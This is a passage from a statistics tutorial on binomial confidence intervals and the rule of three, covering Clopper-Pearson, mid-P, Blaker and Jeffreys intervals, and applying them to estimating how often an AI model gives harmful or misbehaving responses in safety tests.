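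Many textbooks and programs call the Clopper-Pearson interval "exact" because its tail probabilities come from the binomial distribution itself. Its coverage is not exactly 95%, as *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) notes. Some authors instead use "exact" to mean that coverage is at least the nominal level at every sample size. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026), which extends the interval to scores with more than two possible values, uses the word this way. Under either meaning, a tester who reads "exact 95% interval" should expect coverage of 95% or more, and usually 98% or 99% in rare-event tests.

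Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless guaranteed coverage is essential. Thulin (2013) writes in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that some regulatory authorities require this guarantee. A tester can get a narrower interval by relaxing one of the method's properties.

### The mid-P interval

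When testing whether a candidate rate is too low or too high, the Clopper-Pearson method includes the full probability of the observed result in the tail, while the mid-P version includes half. For 3 events in 40 trials, the mid-P upper limit is the rate at which the probability of 2 or fewer events, plus half the probability of exactly 3, equals 2.5%. The lower limit is the rate at which the probability of 4 or more events, plus half the probability of exactly 3, equals 2.5%. The interval is 1.9% to 19.1%.

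This version aims for an average coverage close to 95% across true rates, as *Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* explains. Agresti and Coull, commenting on the paper by Brown and colleagues, thought this version more practical than the Clopper-Pearson interval and "nearly" a gold standard.

The mid-P interval does not guarantee 95% coverage. It counts only half the probability of the observed count, so it can miss the true rate on one side in almost 5% of tests, and in principle on the two sides together in almost 10%. When events are very rare, misses occur only on one side, so coverage stays at 95% or more. With 40 trials, this holds for any true rate below 7.2%, the upper limit of the mid-P interval for 0 events. Just above 7.2%, the interval lies below the true rate whenever a test has no events, which happens in 5% of tests. Another 2.3% miss on the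 other side, so coverage drops to 92.7%.

Brown and colleagues gave a shortcut for calculating mid-P limits, in which the upper limit is the average of two beta quantiles. For 3 events in 40 trials, these are the Clopper-Pearson upper limits for 2 and 3 events. Thulin showed that the formula wrongly treats the inverse of a sum of two functions as the sum of their inverses. In this example, the shortcut gives 18.7% instead of 19.1%, so solving the mid-P equation numerically is safer.

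### Narrower intervals that keep the guarantee

The Clopper-Pearson method allows at most a 2.5% chance of missing the true rate on each side, even where misses on one side are impossible. A method that inverts a single two-sided test can instead allow the whole 5% wherever misses can occur. Sterne proposed one in 1954. For each candidate rate, his test adds up the probabilities of all counts no more likely than the observed one and rejects the candidate if the sum is 5% or less.

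Blaker (2000), in *Confidence curves and improved exact confidence intervals for discrete distributions*, took a similar approach. His test adds the tail probability on the side of the observed count to the largest tail probability on the opposite side that does not exceed it. For 3 events in 40 trials and a candidate rate of 2%, the probability of 3 or more events is 4.6%. The smallest tail on the opposite side, 0 events, has a probability of 44.6%, so nothing is added. Blaker's test rejects 2% because 4.6% is below 5%, while the Clopper-Pearson test does not, because 4.6% is above its limit of 2.5% per side. Blaker's interval for 3 events in 40 trials runs from 2.1% to 19.4%.

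| Method | Interval for 3 in 40 | Coverage at 2% | Coverage at 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 1.6% to 20.4% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Mid-P | 1.9% to 19.1% | 99.2% | 92.8% |
| Blaker | 2.1% to 19.4% | 95.4% | 97.2% |

Blyth and Still (1983) and Casella (1986) refined Sterne's method. Agresti and Min found that, for 10 trials, the Blyth-Still interval was 4.6% to 13.5% shorter in expected length than the Clopper-Pearson interval, depending on the true rate. For 0 events in 10 trials, the upper limit is 26.7% for the Blyth-Still interval, 28.3% for Blaker's and 30.8% for Clopper-Pearson.

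None of these intervals guarantees an error rate of at most 2.5% on each side. Blaker's lower limit of 2.1% is the rate at which 3 or more events have a probability of 5%, so it equals the lower limit of a 90% Clopper-Pearson interval. Quoting only that limit to argue that a model misbehaves at least 2.1% of the time relies on a method that can overstate the rate in up to 5% of tests. Among methods that do guarantee at most 2.5% error on each side, the Clopper-Pearson interval has the shortest average length, according to *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021).

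The improved intervals also have some odd properties. Thulin describes the Blyth-Still-Casella interval as the shortest with guaranteed coverage, but its 90% version need not lie inside its 95% version. Sterne's and Blaker's methods avoid that problem, but the set of rates they include sometimes has a gap. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) also warns of gaps in Blaker's method. Klaschka, who wrote an R package for Blaker's interval, describes a way to close the gaps by slightly raising some of the test's p-values. Blaker proved that no method can always give the shortest intervals, avoid gaps and keep the 90% interval inside the 95% one. Clopper-Pearson does the last two but doesn't always give the shortest intervals.

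A p-value and a confidence interval computed from the same data can also contradict each other. Fay (2010), in *Two-sided Exact Tests and Matching Confidence Intervals for Discrete Data*, warns that common software uses one method for the test and another for the interval. The standard binomial test in the statistics program R uses Sterne's rule for its p-value and the Clopper-Pearson method for its interval. For 3 events in 40 trials and a hypothesized rate of 2%, it reports a p-value of 0.046, which rejects 2% at the 5% level, and a 95% interval that contains 2%. Both results are valid, but a tester should decide before the test which one to report.

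### Clopper-Pearson limits for harmful responses

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the Clopper-Pearson interval to the probability that a language model gives a harmful response to one fixed prompt. In each trial the model writes a new response, and an automatic checker scores it as harmful or harmless, in most experiments by searching for listed words. Repeated responses to a single prompt are independent and have the same probability of harm, so the binomial model fits them better than it fits most AI tests.

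Their illustration uses 99% intervals, which allow at most a 0.5% chance of error on each side. The 99% interval for 3 in 40 would run from 0.9% to 24.8%. They sampled responses to the same prompt at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is. At 0.7, no harmful responses appeared and the lower limit stayed at zero. At 1.0, four appeared and both limits rose sharply.

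Nazeri and colleagues have three complaints about the method, but the first two apply to any interval based on a sample, not just to Clopper-Pearson. The first is that the lower limit is zero unless the tester draws an enormous number of responses. This is true, because a test with no events cannot rule out a true rate of zero. If the true rate were one in a million, a tester would need about 693,000 responses for an even chance of seeing at least one event. The second complaint is that the limits hold only with a chosen level of confidence.

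Third, the limits do not move steadily in one direction as the sample grows. After 3 events in 40 trials, a 41st trial without an event would change the 95% interval to 1.5%–19.9%, and a 41st trial with an event would change it to 2.7%–23.1%. These changes are the right response to new evidence. They are a problem only if the tester stops when the interval looks good, because the coverage guarantee assumes that the number of trials was fixed in advance.

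Their alternative calculates a lower bound on the rate of harmful responses without sampling. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole response is the product of these. The algorithm searches through responses, guided by patterns in the model's internal activity that are associated with harmful text, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. The search may miss some harmful responses, so the total cannot exceed the true rate. Given the checker's verdicts, this bound is certain, and it can only rise as the search continues.

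Nazeri and colleagues gave both methods a budget of 1,000 tokens and used 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals. With Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, the Clopper-Pearson lower limit was zero in all ten settings and the upper limit was between 3.8% and 5.2%. The search found a positive lower bound in every setting, but the highest was about 6 in 10 million.

With a fixed token budget, the number of responses also depends on their length. In an experiment with Microsoft's Phi-4, the upper limits of 24.7%, 26.4% and 28.4% correspond to no events in 13, 12 and 11 responses. If harmful responses tend to be longer or shorter than harmless ones, the number of trials depends on the outcomes, and the 95% guarantee no longer strictly holds.

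When harmful responses are common enough to appear in the sample, Clopper-Pearson gives a much tighter lower bound. In one setting with the larger Llama 3.1 8B, 8.6% of the sampled responses were harmful and the interval ran from 2.4% to 20.7%, while the search gave a lower bound of about 4 in a billion. The search also provides no upper bound, so it can prove that a model sometimes produces harmful responses but not that they are rare.

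## The Jeffreys interval and the effect of the prior

The methods so far treat the true rate as a fixed unknown number. In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst describes beliefs about the rate with a probability distribution, called the prior, and uses the data to revise it into the posterior distribution. The Jeffreys interval comes from a Bayesian analysis with a prior that adds very little information to the count.

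### Updating a beta prior

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior density at each rate is proportional to the prior density there times the probability of the observed count at that rate. Beta distributions make this easy, because their density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$, which has the same form as the binomial probability. For x events in n trials, the product is

$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}\times p^{x}(1-p)^{n-x}=p^{a+x-1}(1-p)^{b+n-x-1}$$

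This is again a beta density, so a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a + x, b + n − x) posterior. The analyst adds the events to one parameter and the non-events to the other. The mean of the posterior shows how much the prior contributes:

$$\frac{a+x}{a+b+n}=\frac{n}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{x}{n}+\frac{a+b}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b}$$

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the observed share and the prior mean. A Beta(a, b) prior has the same weight as a + b trials, of which a were events.

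### The Jeffreys prior and its interval for 3 in 40

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), is a natural choice for an analyst with no opinion, but "no opinion" then depends on the scale, because a prior that is flat for the rate p is not flat for the odds, p/(1 − p). In 1946 Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives equivalent priors on every scale by making the prior density proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. The Fisher information measures how precisely the data can distinguish a rate from nearby rates. For n binomial trials it is n/(p(1 − p)), so the prior is proportional to $p^{-1/2}(1-p)^{-1/2}$, which is Beta(1/2, 1/2).

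The Jeffreys prior has its highest density near 0% and 100%. It puts 6.4% of its probability on rates below 1%, compared with 1% for the uniform prior, and it carries only as much weight as one trial.

For 3 events in 40 trials the posterior is Beta(3.5, 37.5). The Jeffreys interval cuts off 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end and runs from 2.2% to 18.7%. In Python:

```python
from scipy.stats import beta

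x, n, a, b = 3, 40, 0.5, 0.5
print(beta.ppf([0.025, 0.975], a + x, b + n - x))   # about 0.0216 and 0.1868
```

An analyst could instead take the rates with the highest posterior density, which gives the shortest interval. Brown and colleagues found that this version is harder to compute and has worse coverage.

Jeffreys' rule uses the Fisher information, which depends on the design of the test, so the same counts can give different intervals under different designs. Suppose one tester fixes 40 trials in advance and sees 3 events, while another runs trials until the third event, which comes on trial 40. The probability of each result is proportional to the same function of p. Yet Jeffreys' rule gives the second tester a different prior, proportional to $p^{-1}(1-p)^{-1/2}$, and an interval from 1.6% to 17.1%. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009)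 reports that the statistician Geisser rejected the Jeffreys prior because it violates the likelihood principle, under which such results should lead to the same conclusions. He preferred the uniform prior, but other statisticians replied that the uniform prior causes problems when the rate is near 1 or, as with rare misbehavior, near 0.

### Credible intervals and confidence intervals

The Jeffreys interval is a credible interval, so given the prior and the binomial model, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying between 2.2% and 18.7%. A confidence interval doesn't support this kind of statement because it doesn't use a prior. The 95% probability is therefore only as reliable as the prior.

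The 95% in a Jeffreys interval is a posterior probability, not coverage. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) notes that Bayesian intervals are not designed for any particular coverage but can have good coverage in practice. *Modular optical fault-tolerant quantum computation via an interface between verified resources* (2026) labels its Jeffreys limits "posterior credible statements, not Clopper–Pearson coverage guarantees". For 3 misbehaviors in 40 trials, the one-sided 95% Jeffreys upper limit is 16.6%.

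### Why the coverage is close to 95%

For any prior, if the true rates of many models followed it, an interval with 95% posterior probability after every count would contain the true rate in exactly 95% of tests overall. This is an average over the prior, so coverage at particular rates could still be far above or below 95%.

The Jeffreys prior spreads the errors much more evenly. Malay Ghosh gives the intuition in a comment published with the paper by Brown and colleagues. When data are normal with a known variance, a uniform prior on the mean gives one-sided credible limits identical to one-sided confidence limits. Binomial data differ because the variance of the observed share depends on p. On the scale of arcsin(√p), however, the variance is nearly the same at every rate, and the estimate is roughly normal in large samples. A uniform prior on that scale therefore gives approximately correct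 coverage, and it is equivalent to the Jeffreys prior on p.

Welch and Peers proved the general result for continuous data in 1963. For counts, it holds only after averaging out the jumps in coverage. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), a paper on estimating the share of relevant items that a search finds, reports that the 95% Jeffreys interval has a mean coverage of 95.1% with only 20 trials.

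The Jeffreys interval's advantage over the Wilson interval is clearest for one-sided claims. Brown and colleagues explain that the Wilson interval's errors at its two ends have opposite signs and largely cancel in the two-sided coverage. For 3 in 40, if the true rate equals the lower limit, the probability of 3 or more events is 5.5% for Jeffreys and 8.4% for Wilson. If the true rate equals the upper limit, the probability of 3 or fewer is 4.4% for Jeffreys and 3.0% for Wilson. The Jeffreys lower limit is therefore safer than Wilson's for arguing that a model misbehaves at least that often, though Clopper-Pearson keeps the corresponding probability at 2.5%.

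### The link to the mid-P interval

The Jeffreys interval can also be derived without a prior, by changing the event counts in the Clopper-Pearson formulas. For 3 events in 40 trials, Clopper-Pearson takes its lower limit from Beta(3, 38) and its upper limit from Beta(4, 37). Using 3.5 events for the lower limit and 2.5 for the upper changes both distributions to Beta(3.5, 37.5), which gives the Jeffreys limits. This moves each limit inward by half an event, the reverse of Casella's continuity correction, so the Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval.

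The mid-P method counts half the probability of the observed result, which has nearly the same effect. For one-sided upper limits, *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* proves that, at every true rate, no method whose limits rise with the count has coverage closer to the nominal level than mid-P. Mid-P is therefore a good benchmark, and the Jeffreys interval comes close to it. The mid-P interval for 3 in 40 is 1.9% to 19.1%, slightly wider than the Jeffreys interval.

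Brown and colleagues present the Jeffreys and mid-P intervals as almost equal, but they derive this from a shortcut formula for mid-P that Thulin later showed to be inexact. The shortcut gives an upper limit of 18.7%, the same as Jeffreys, so the Jeffreys interval is closer to the shortcut than to the true mid-P interval.

### The drop in coverage near zero and its repair

With no events in 40 trials, the 2.5% quantile of the Jeffreys posterior is 0.0012%. An interval starting there would exclude every lower rate, even though observing no events is no evidence against a rate of zero. Brown and colleagues therefore set the lower limit to 0 when there are no events, and the upper limit to 100% when every trial produces one.

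Coverage still drops sharply at two places near zero. The interval for 0 events stops at 6.05%, so it misses a slightly higher true rate whenever the model has no events, which happens in 8.2% of 40-trial tests. The interval for 1 event starts at 0.27%, so a slightly lower true rate is missed whenever the model misbehaves at least once. Brown and colleagues propose a modified interval that uses the Clopper-Pearson upper limit, $1-0.025^{1/n}$, for 0 events and a lower limit of 0 for 1 event. They make the mirror-image changes near 100%.

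| Limit, 40 trials | Ordinary | Modified | Where coverage drops | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper, 0 events | 6.05% | 8.8% | just above 6.05% | 88.6% | 96.8% |
| Lower, 1 event | 0.27% | 0% | just below 0.27% | 89.7% | 99.5% |

The change does not affect the interval for 3 events. Brown and colleagues admitted that they had no fundamental justification for it, though they had one for their correction to the Wilson interval.

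Corcoran and Mehta, also commenting on the paper, objected that the Jeffreys interval had the lowest average coverage of the three recommended methods and that its coverage could fall well below the nominal level at true rates between 5% and 20%. The modification only partly fixes these problems. With 40 trials, the modified interval's coverage is still only about 92% at true rates just above 11.1%, the upper limit of the interval for 1 event.

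### Three priors for 3 in 40

The Jeffreys and uniform priors both put half their probability on rates above 50%, and few testers believe that about a serious misbehavior. Someone who expects it to be rare might choose Beta(1, 49), which has a mean of 2% and puts 95% of its probability below 5.9%. This is the posterior from a uniform prior and 48 clean trials. Using it on the new data, 3 events in 40 trials, therefore gives the same result as a uniform prior and 3 events in 88 trials.

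| Prior | Posterior | 95% credible interval | Posterior mean | Weight of prior in the mean | Probability that the rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | Beta(3.5, 37.5) | 2.2% to 18.7% | 8.5% | 2.4% | 78% |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | Beta(4, 38) | 2.7% to 19.9% | 9.5% | 4.8% | 85% |
| Rare behavior, Beta(1, 49) | Beta(4, 86) | 1.2% to 9.5% | 4.4% | 55.6% | 34% |

Switching from the Jeffreys prior to the uniform prior raises the limits by 0.6 and 1.2 percentage points, which is small compared with the width of either interval. The Beta(1, 49) prior halves the upper limit, and more than half of the posterior mean comes from the prior. Suppose a company will release the model only if its rate is probably below 5%. The analyst with the Beta(1, 49) prior would approve the release, and the other two would not.

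Not every Beta(a, a) prior works well for rare events, although Ghosh suggested that any of them would do well for a binomial rate and named Beta(2, 2) as a choice as good as Jeffreys. With 3 events in 40 trials, the Beta(2, 2) prior adds the equivalent of two events to the three observed and gives an interval from 3.9% to 22.1%. This interval excludes a true rate of 3%, even though almost 12% of tests at that rate would produce 3 or more events.

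### Informative priors and readers who disagree

*Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) observes that in virtually all investigations the experimenters have some idea of how large the rate is. For example, a developer may have tested an earlier version of the model on the same scenarios, and ignoring those trials wastes expensive data. If a prior based on them is right, the interval is narrower for the same number of new trials.

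There is a precedent in drug regulation. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes the final-stage trial of Rebyota, a treatment to prevent repeated *C. difficile* infections. The trial's main analysis formally incorporated data from an earlier trial of the same product, and the FDA approved Rebyota in 2022. The draft also describes analyses that borrowed adult data for children with type 2 diabetes. Reviewers accepted these analyses after concluding that the disease was similar enough in both groups.

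The equivalent question for an AI model is whether the old version's trials are relevant to the new one. Further training may have changed the behavior under test, in which case the 48 clean trials in the Beta(1, 49) prior describe a different model. A test result that is surprising under the prior is some evidence of this. Under that prior, a 40-trial test would produce 3 or more events 8.7% of the time, so the result is mildly surprising but doesn't refute the prior.

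A wrong prior can greatly reduce coverage. With 40 trials, the Beta(1, 49) intervals contain a true rate of 2% in 99.9% of tests, but a true rate of 10% in only 58%, because every count from 0 to 3 gives an upper limit below 10%. The intervals miss the true rate for models that misbehave more than the tester expected, which are the models a safety test most needs to catch.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* uses uniform priors throughout so that the benchmark results determine the error bars. The paper accepts that informative priors can give tighter intervals, but argues that getting the best coverage and width requires true prior information, which is usually unavailable or unreliable. It also reports that uniform-prior intervals generally cover no worse than Wald-type intervals when models do very well or very badly. That experiment shows that a vague prior is fairly safe when it is wrong,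 but it did not test a wrong informative prior.

A developer may sincerely hold the Beta(1, 49) prior while an outside auditor sees no reason to, and the developer benefits from a low reported rate. An auditor who sees an interval based on that prior can't tell from it what the 40 trials showed. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reads the FDA draft as asking drug companies to justify their priors, especially when they borrow outside information, and to evaluate in advance how the design would perform. The draft has separate sections on measuring the prior's influence and on sensitivity analyses, which repeat a calculation under other assumptions.

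This takes little work for a yes-or-no test. A tester can publish the count, 3 in 40, with the Jeffreys interval, and separately give the result under an informative prior, with its parameters and the reasons for them. A reader who prefers another beta prior can get the posterior by adding 3 to the prior's first parameter and 37 to its second. More trials would also narrow the difference between results under different priors. With 30 events in 400 trials, the posterior mean is 7.6% under the Jeffreys prior and 6.9% under Beta(1, 49), whose weight in that mean has fallen to 11%.

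## Zero events and the rule of three

If none of n independent trials produced an event, the observed rate and the lower confidence limit are both 0%. By the rule of three, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 3/n, which is 7.5% for 40 trials.

### Deriving the rule

At a true rate of p, one trial produces no event with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all produce none with probability $(1-p)^n$. This probability falls as p rises. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which it reaches 5%:

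$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 40 trials, the bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/40} = 0.072$, or 7.2%. A model with a higher rate would have no events in 40 trials less than 5% of the time, so test inversion rejects every rate above 7.2%. The 7.2% bound is the Clopper-Pearson upper bound for x = 0.

The shortcut comes from taking logarithms of both sides, which gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 2.996/n, which rounds to 3/n. Both the approximation and the rounding raise the limit, so the rule is conservative. It gives 15% for 20 trials, compared with an exact bound of 13.9%, and 30% for 10 trials, compared with 25.9%. For 3 trials it gives a useless 100%, while the exact bound is 63%.

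The numerator is the negative natural logarithm of the allowed error, so it changes with the confidence level. Medical Algorithms' *Rule of thumb by Rumke for the upper confidence limits* lists 3, 4.61 and 5.30, which correspond to 95%, 99% and 99.5% confidence. For 40 trials with no misbehavior, the exact 99% upper bound is 10.9%.

### The two-sided limit and the other methods

A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% error on each side, so its upper limit solves $(1-p)^n = 0.025$. The natural logarithm of 0.025 is −3.69, so the shortcut becomes 3.69/n. For 40 trials the exact limit is 8.8%, as the statistician Martin Bland reports in *Detecting a single event*, a talk for the British Standards Institution.

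With no events, a two-sided 95% interval starts at 0%, so it cannot lie above the true rate. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero*, a help page for the statistics program Prism, therefore describes the interval as having 97.5% confidence.

Using a two-sided interval when events occur and the one-sided bound approximated by 3/n when they don't breaks the 95% coverage guarantee. At a true rate of 7.25%, 4.9% of 40-trial tests would have no events and give an upper bound of 7.2%, just below the true rate. Another 2.4% would have 7 or more events and give a Clopper-Pearson interval entirely above the true rate, so coverage would be 92.7%. A tester should decide before the test whether to report a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval.

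The intervals from the methods in earlier sections differ more at zero events than at three. The table gives their upper limits for 0 events in 40 trials. The last column shows the value each one-sided limit approaches as n grows.

| Method | Two-sided 95% | One-sided 95% | One-sided, large n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Wilson | 8.8% | 6.3% | 2.71/n |
| Clopper-Pearson | 8.8% | 7.2% | 3.00/n |
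| Mid-P | 7.2% | 5.6% | 2.30/n |
| Jeffreys | 6.05% | 4.7% | 1.92/n |
| Uniform prior | 8.6% | 7.0% | 3.00/n |

When x is 0, the Wilson upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). Its agreement with Clopper-Pearson at 40 trials is a coincidence. In large tests, the two-sided 95% upper limits are about 3.84/n for Wilson and 3.69/n for Clopper-Pearson.

*The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) showed that no other popular frequentist method leads to the rule of three. If one report gives "0 in 40, upper limit 4.7%" and another gives "0 in 40, upper limit 8.8%", the evidence behind them may be identical.

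### From medicine to corrected versions of the rule

Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, made the rule widely known. Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline that had never had a fatal accident. Another was a new contrast agent for X-rays that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old agent caused about 15 per 10,000. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's known risk, so this result could not show that the new agent was safer.

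Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, brought the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting zero deaths or complications from keyhole operations. They collected published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel, and applied the rule to each. The upper limits ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations. They considered it premature, or even irresponsible, to call a technique the method of choice based on one such study.

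Eypasch and colleagues also warned against reading the limit as an estimate of risk. A small series has a higher limit because it contains less information, not necessarily because its patients are in greater danger. For the same reason, zero events do not always support a stronger safety claim than a few events do. A model with 3 events in 400 trials has a one-sided upper bound of 1.9%, compared with 7.2% for a model with none in 40.

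*A Look at the Rule of Three* (Jovanovic and Levy, 1997) derives a Bayesian version of the rule that refines it for small tests. With a uniform prior, the posterior after n trials with no events is Beta(1, n + 1), and its 95% quantile is close to 3/(n + 1). With a Beta(1, b) prior, the limit is about 3/(n + b).

Richard Browne proposed 3/(n + 1.7) as a more accurate shortcut than 3/n for people who do not use priors. His letter appears in Browne and Eddings (2002), comments on *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. He calculated that 3/n is 7.8% too high at 20 trials and more than 20% too high below 9. His formula is within about 1% of the exact bound for any n of 3 or more. For 40 trials, it gives 7.19%, compared with an exact bound of 7.22%.

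Browne also misprinted the exact formula, with 0.95 where 0.05 belongs. In his reply, Robert Winkler, who co-wrote the article, took this as evidence for Browne's remark that few people know the formula. He added that nobody needs a rule for use away from a computer any more. That is fair for anyone writing a report, but 3/n is still a quick way to check someone else's claim.

### How much the prior matters when nothing happened

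Tuyl and colleagues found that, of the priors analysts commonly use when they have no particular opinion, only the uniform prior (which they call the Bayes-Laplace prior) and one proposed by Arnold Zellner agree with the rule of three.

After many trials with no events, the posterior depends almost entirely on the prior's shape near zero. The uniform and Zellner priors have a finite density there, so np follows nearly the same distribution under both, and its 95% quantile is 3.00. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on tiny rates, which lowers the quantile to 1.92. With 3 events in 40 trials, switching between the uniform and Jeffreys priors barely mattered, because the events rule out tiny rates. With 0 events in 40 trials, the one-sided upper limit is 7.0% under the uniform prior and 4.7% under the Jeffreys prior.

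Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, took this disagreement as a reason to abandon such priors here. Across all Beta(a, a) priors with a between 0 and 1, the 95% limit for the 167 patients ranged from almost zero to 1.8%. They concluded that an analysis that depends so heavily on the choice of prior cannot count as objective. They also objected that all these priors put half their probability on rates above 50%.

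They recommend that analysts state their own expectations in the prior. In the contrast example, they set the prior mean at the old agent's 0.15% and assumed a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) distribution fits both. After 167 patients with no events, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the 95% limit is 0.11%, one sixteenth of the rule-of-three limit. When they kept the prior mean and varied the prior's weight from 1 to 5,000 patients, the limit never rose above 0.4%.

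The example also shows how an informative prior can go wrong. A beta distribution with a first parameter of 0.042 puts about two thirds of its probability on rates below one in a million. Someone who chose it to mean only "probably about as risky as the old agent" has assumed that the new agent is most likely harmless. The posterior limit of 0.11% is even below the old agent's risk, although an equally risky agent would cause no reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time. Winkler and colleagues are right that the prior matters most when there are few data, but that gives a reader who doubts the prior a reason to ask for the count.

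Their second argument is that a "conservative" upper limit can make an alarm look less serious than it is. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a genetic screening program that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she was ill depended on the test's false-positive rate, for which the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.023%. With a prevalence of 1 in 250,000, that limit makes the chance of illness just under 2%. Replacing it with 1 in 14,000, the posterior mean from a prior based on expert advice, raises the chance to 5.3%. A tester who assumed the worst-case false-alarm rate for a monitor that flags AI misbehavior would underrate a real alarm in the same way.

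In the second of the two letters, Wesley Eddings proposed avoiding both priors and coverage by comparing how probable the data are at different rates. A test with no events is certain to occur if the true rate is zero and has a probability of exactly 5% if the true rate is at the one-sided bound, so the result is 20 times less probable at the bound than at zero. Statisticians who use this method typically choose ratios of 8 or 32, which give limits of 5.1% and 8.3% for 40 trials. Winkler agreed that reporting these likelihoods is a good idea, but thought it insufficient for people who have to make decisions.

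Some decisions need a single estimate instead of a limit. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) when there are no events, which is 1% for 40 trials. In one of their examples, the national rate of preventable deaths from sepsis was 1%, and a hospital that changed its sepsis treatment then had no preventable deaths in 50 patients. Their formula gives 0.8%, which they read as a reduction in risk. But if the hospital's rate had stayed at 1%, it would still have had a 60% chance of seeing no preventable deaths in 50 patients, so the data do not show that the risk fell.

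### One, two or three events

The derivation extends to small positive counts with the Poisson approximation from the repaired Wilson limits, where λ = np is the expected number of events. For x events, the one-sided upper bound is the λ at which x or fewer events have a probability of 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda}\left(1+\lambda+\dots+\frac{\lambda^x}{x!}\right)=0.05$$

When no events are observed, the one-sided 95% Poisson upper limit on the expected number of events is λ = 2.996, which the rule of three rounds to 3. For 1, 2 and 3 events, the limits are 4.74, 6.30 and 7.75. Dividing the limit by the number of trials, n, gives an approximate upper bound on the misbehavior rate.

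| Events | Numerator | Approximate bound, 40 trials | Exact bound, 40 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 4.74 | 11.9% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 15.7% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 7.75 | 19.4% | 18.3% |

The first event raises the numerator by 1.75 and the third by only 1.46. Like the original rule, this approximation is slightly too high, and the error shrinks as n grows.

### Trials needed for a bound, and the chance of missing a behavior

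The formula can also be solved for the number of event-free trials a tester needs to claim a rate below some target. The last column of the table assumes one event instead of none.

| Target rate | Rule of three | Exact, one-sided | Exact, two-sided | One-sided, with 1 event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 59 | 72 | 93 |
| 1% | 300 | 299 | 368 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 2,995 | 3,688 | 4,742 |

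Lowering the target tenfold requires about ten times as many trials. For a two-sided limit of 1%, Bland suggests 350 cases with no events, because his table rounds the exact limit of 1.05% to 1.0%.

A tester who plans 299 trials and sees one event may want to extend the test to 473 trials and still claim the 1% bound. If the true rate is 1%, the original plan certifies the model in 5.0% of tests. Allowing the extension adds the cases with one event in the first 299 trials and none in the next 174, which raises the error to 7.6%. The tester has to choose between 299 and 473 trials in advance.

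The same equation gives the chance that a small test misses a rare behavior. A model that misbehaves in 1% of trials has a 67% chance of completing 40 trials without an event. That chance is 82% at a rate of 0.5%, 96% at 0.1%, and 13% at 5%. Bland calculates that a tester needs 229 trials for a 90% chance of seeing at least one event when the true rate is 1%. A 95% chance requires 299 trials, which is also the number of event-free trials needed to bound the rate below 1%.

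### From one trial to thousands of later runs

Even a small upper bound on the per-trial rate can allow many events once people use the model. After 40 clean trials, the one-sided bound is 7.2%, which allows an average of about 720 events in 10,000 later runs. After 2,995 clean trials, the bound is 0.1%, which still allows an average of 10, and at that rate at least one event in those runs would be nearly certain.

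For a single catastrophic event, the relevant quantity is the probability that it happens at all. If later runs are independent and resemble the tested ones, m of them produce at least one event with probability $1-(1-p)^m$. Putting in the exact bound for p gives a 95% upper limit on this probability:

$$1-0.05^{\,m/n}$$

The upper limit on the chance of at least one misbehavior in later runs depends only on the ratio of later runs to clean trials. After 3,000 clean trials, it is 3% for the next 30 runs, 26% for the next 300, and 95% for the next 3,000. To keep it at 5%, a tester needs about 58 clean trials for every later run, or 584,000 for a deployment of 10,000 runs. That many trials of an expensive multi-step test would cost too much, so zero-event testing alone cannot support a 5% limit for a deployment of that size.

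These are worst cases, and predictions from the posterior are less pessimistic. After n runs with no events, the chance of at least one event in the next n runs is about 50% with a uniform prior and about 29% with the Jeffreys prior.

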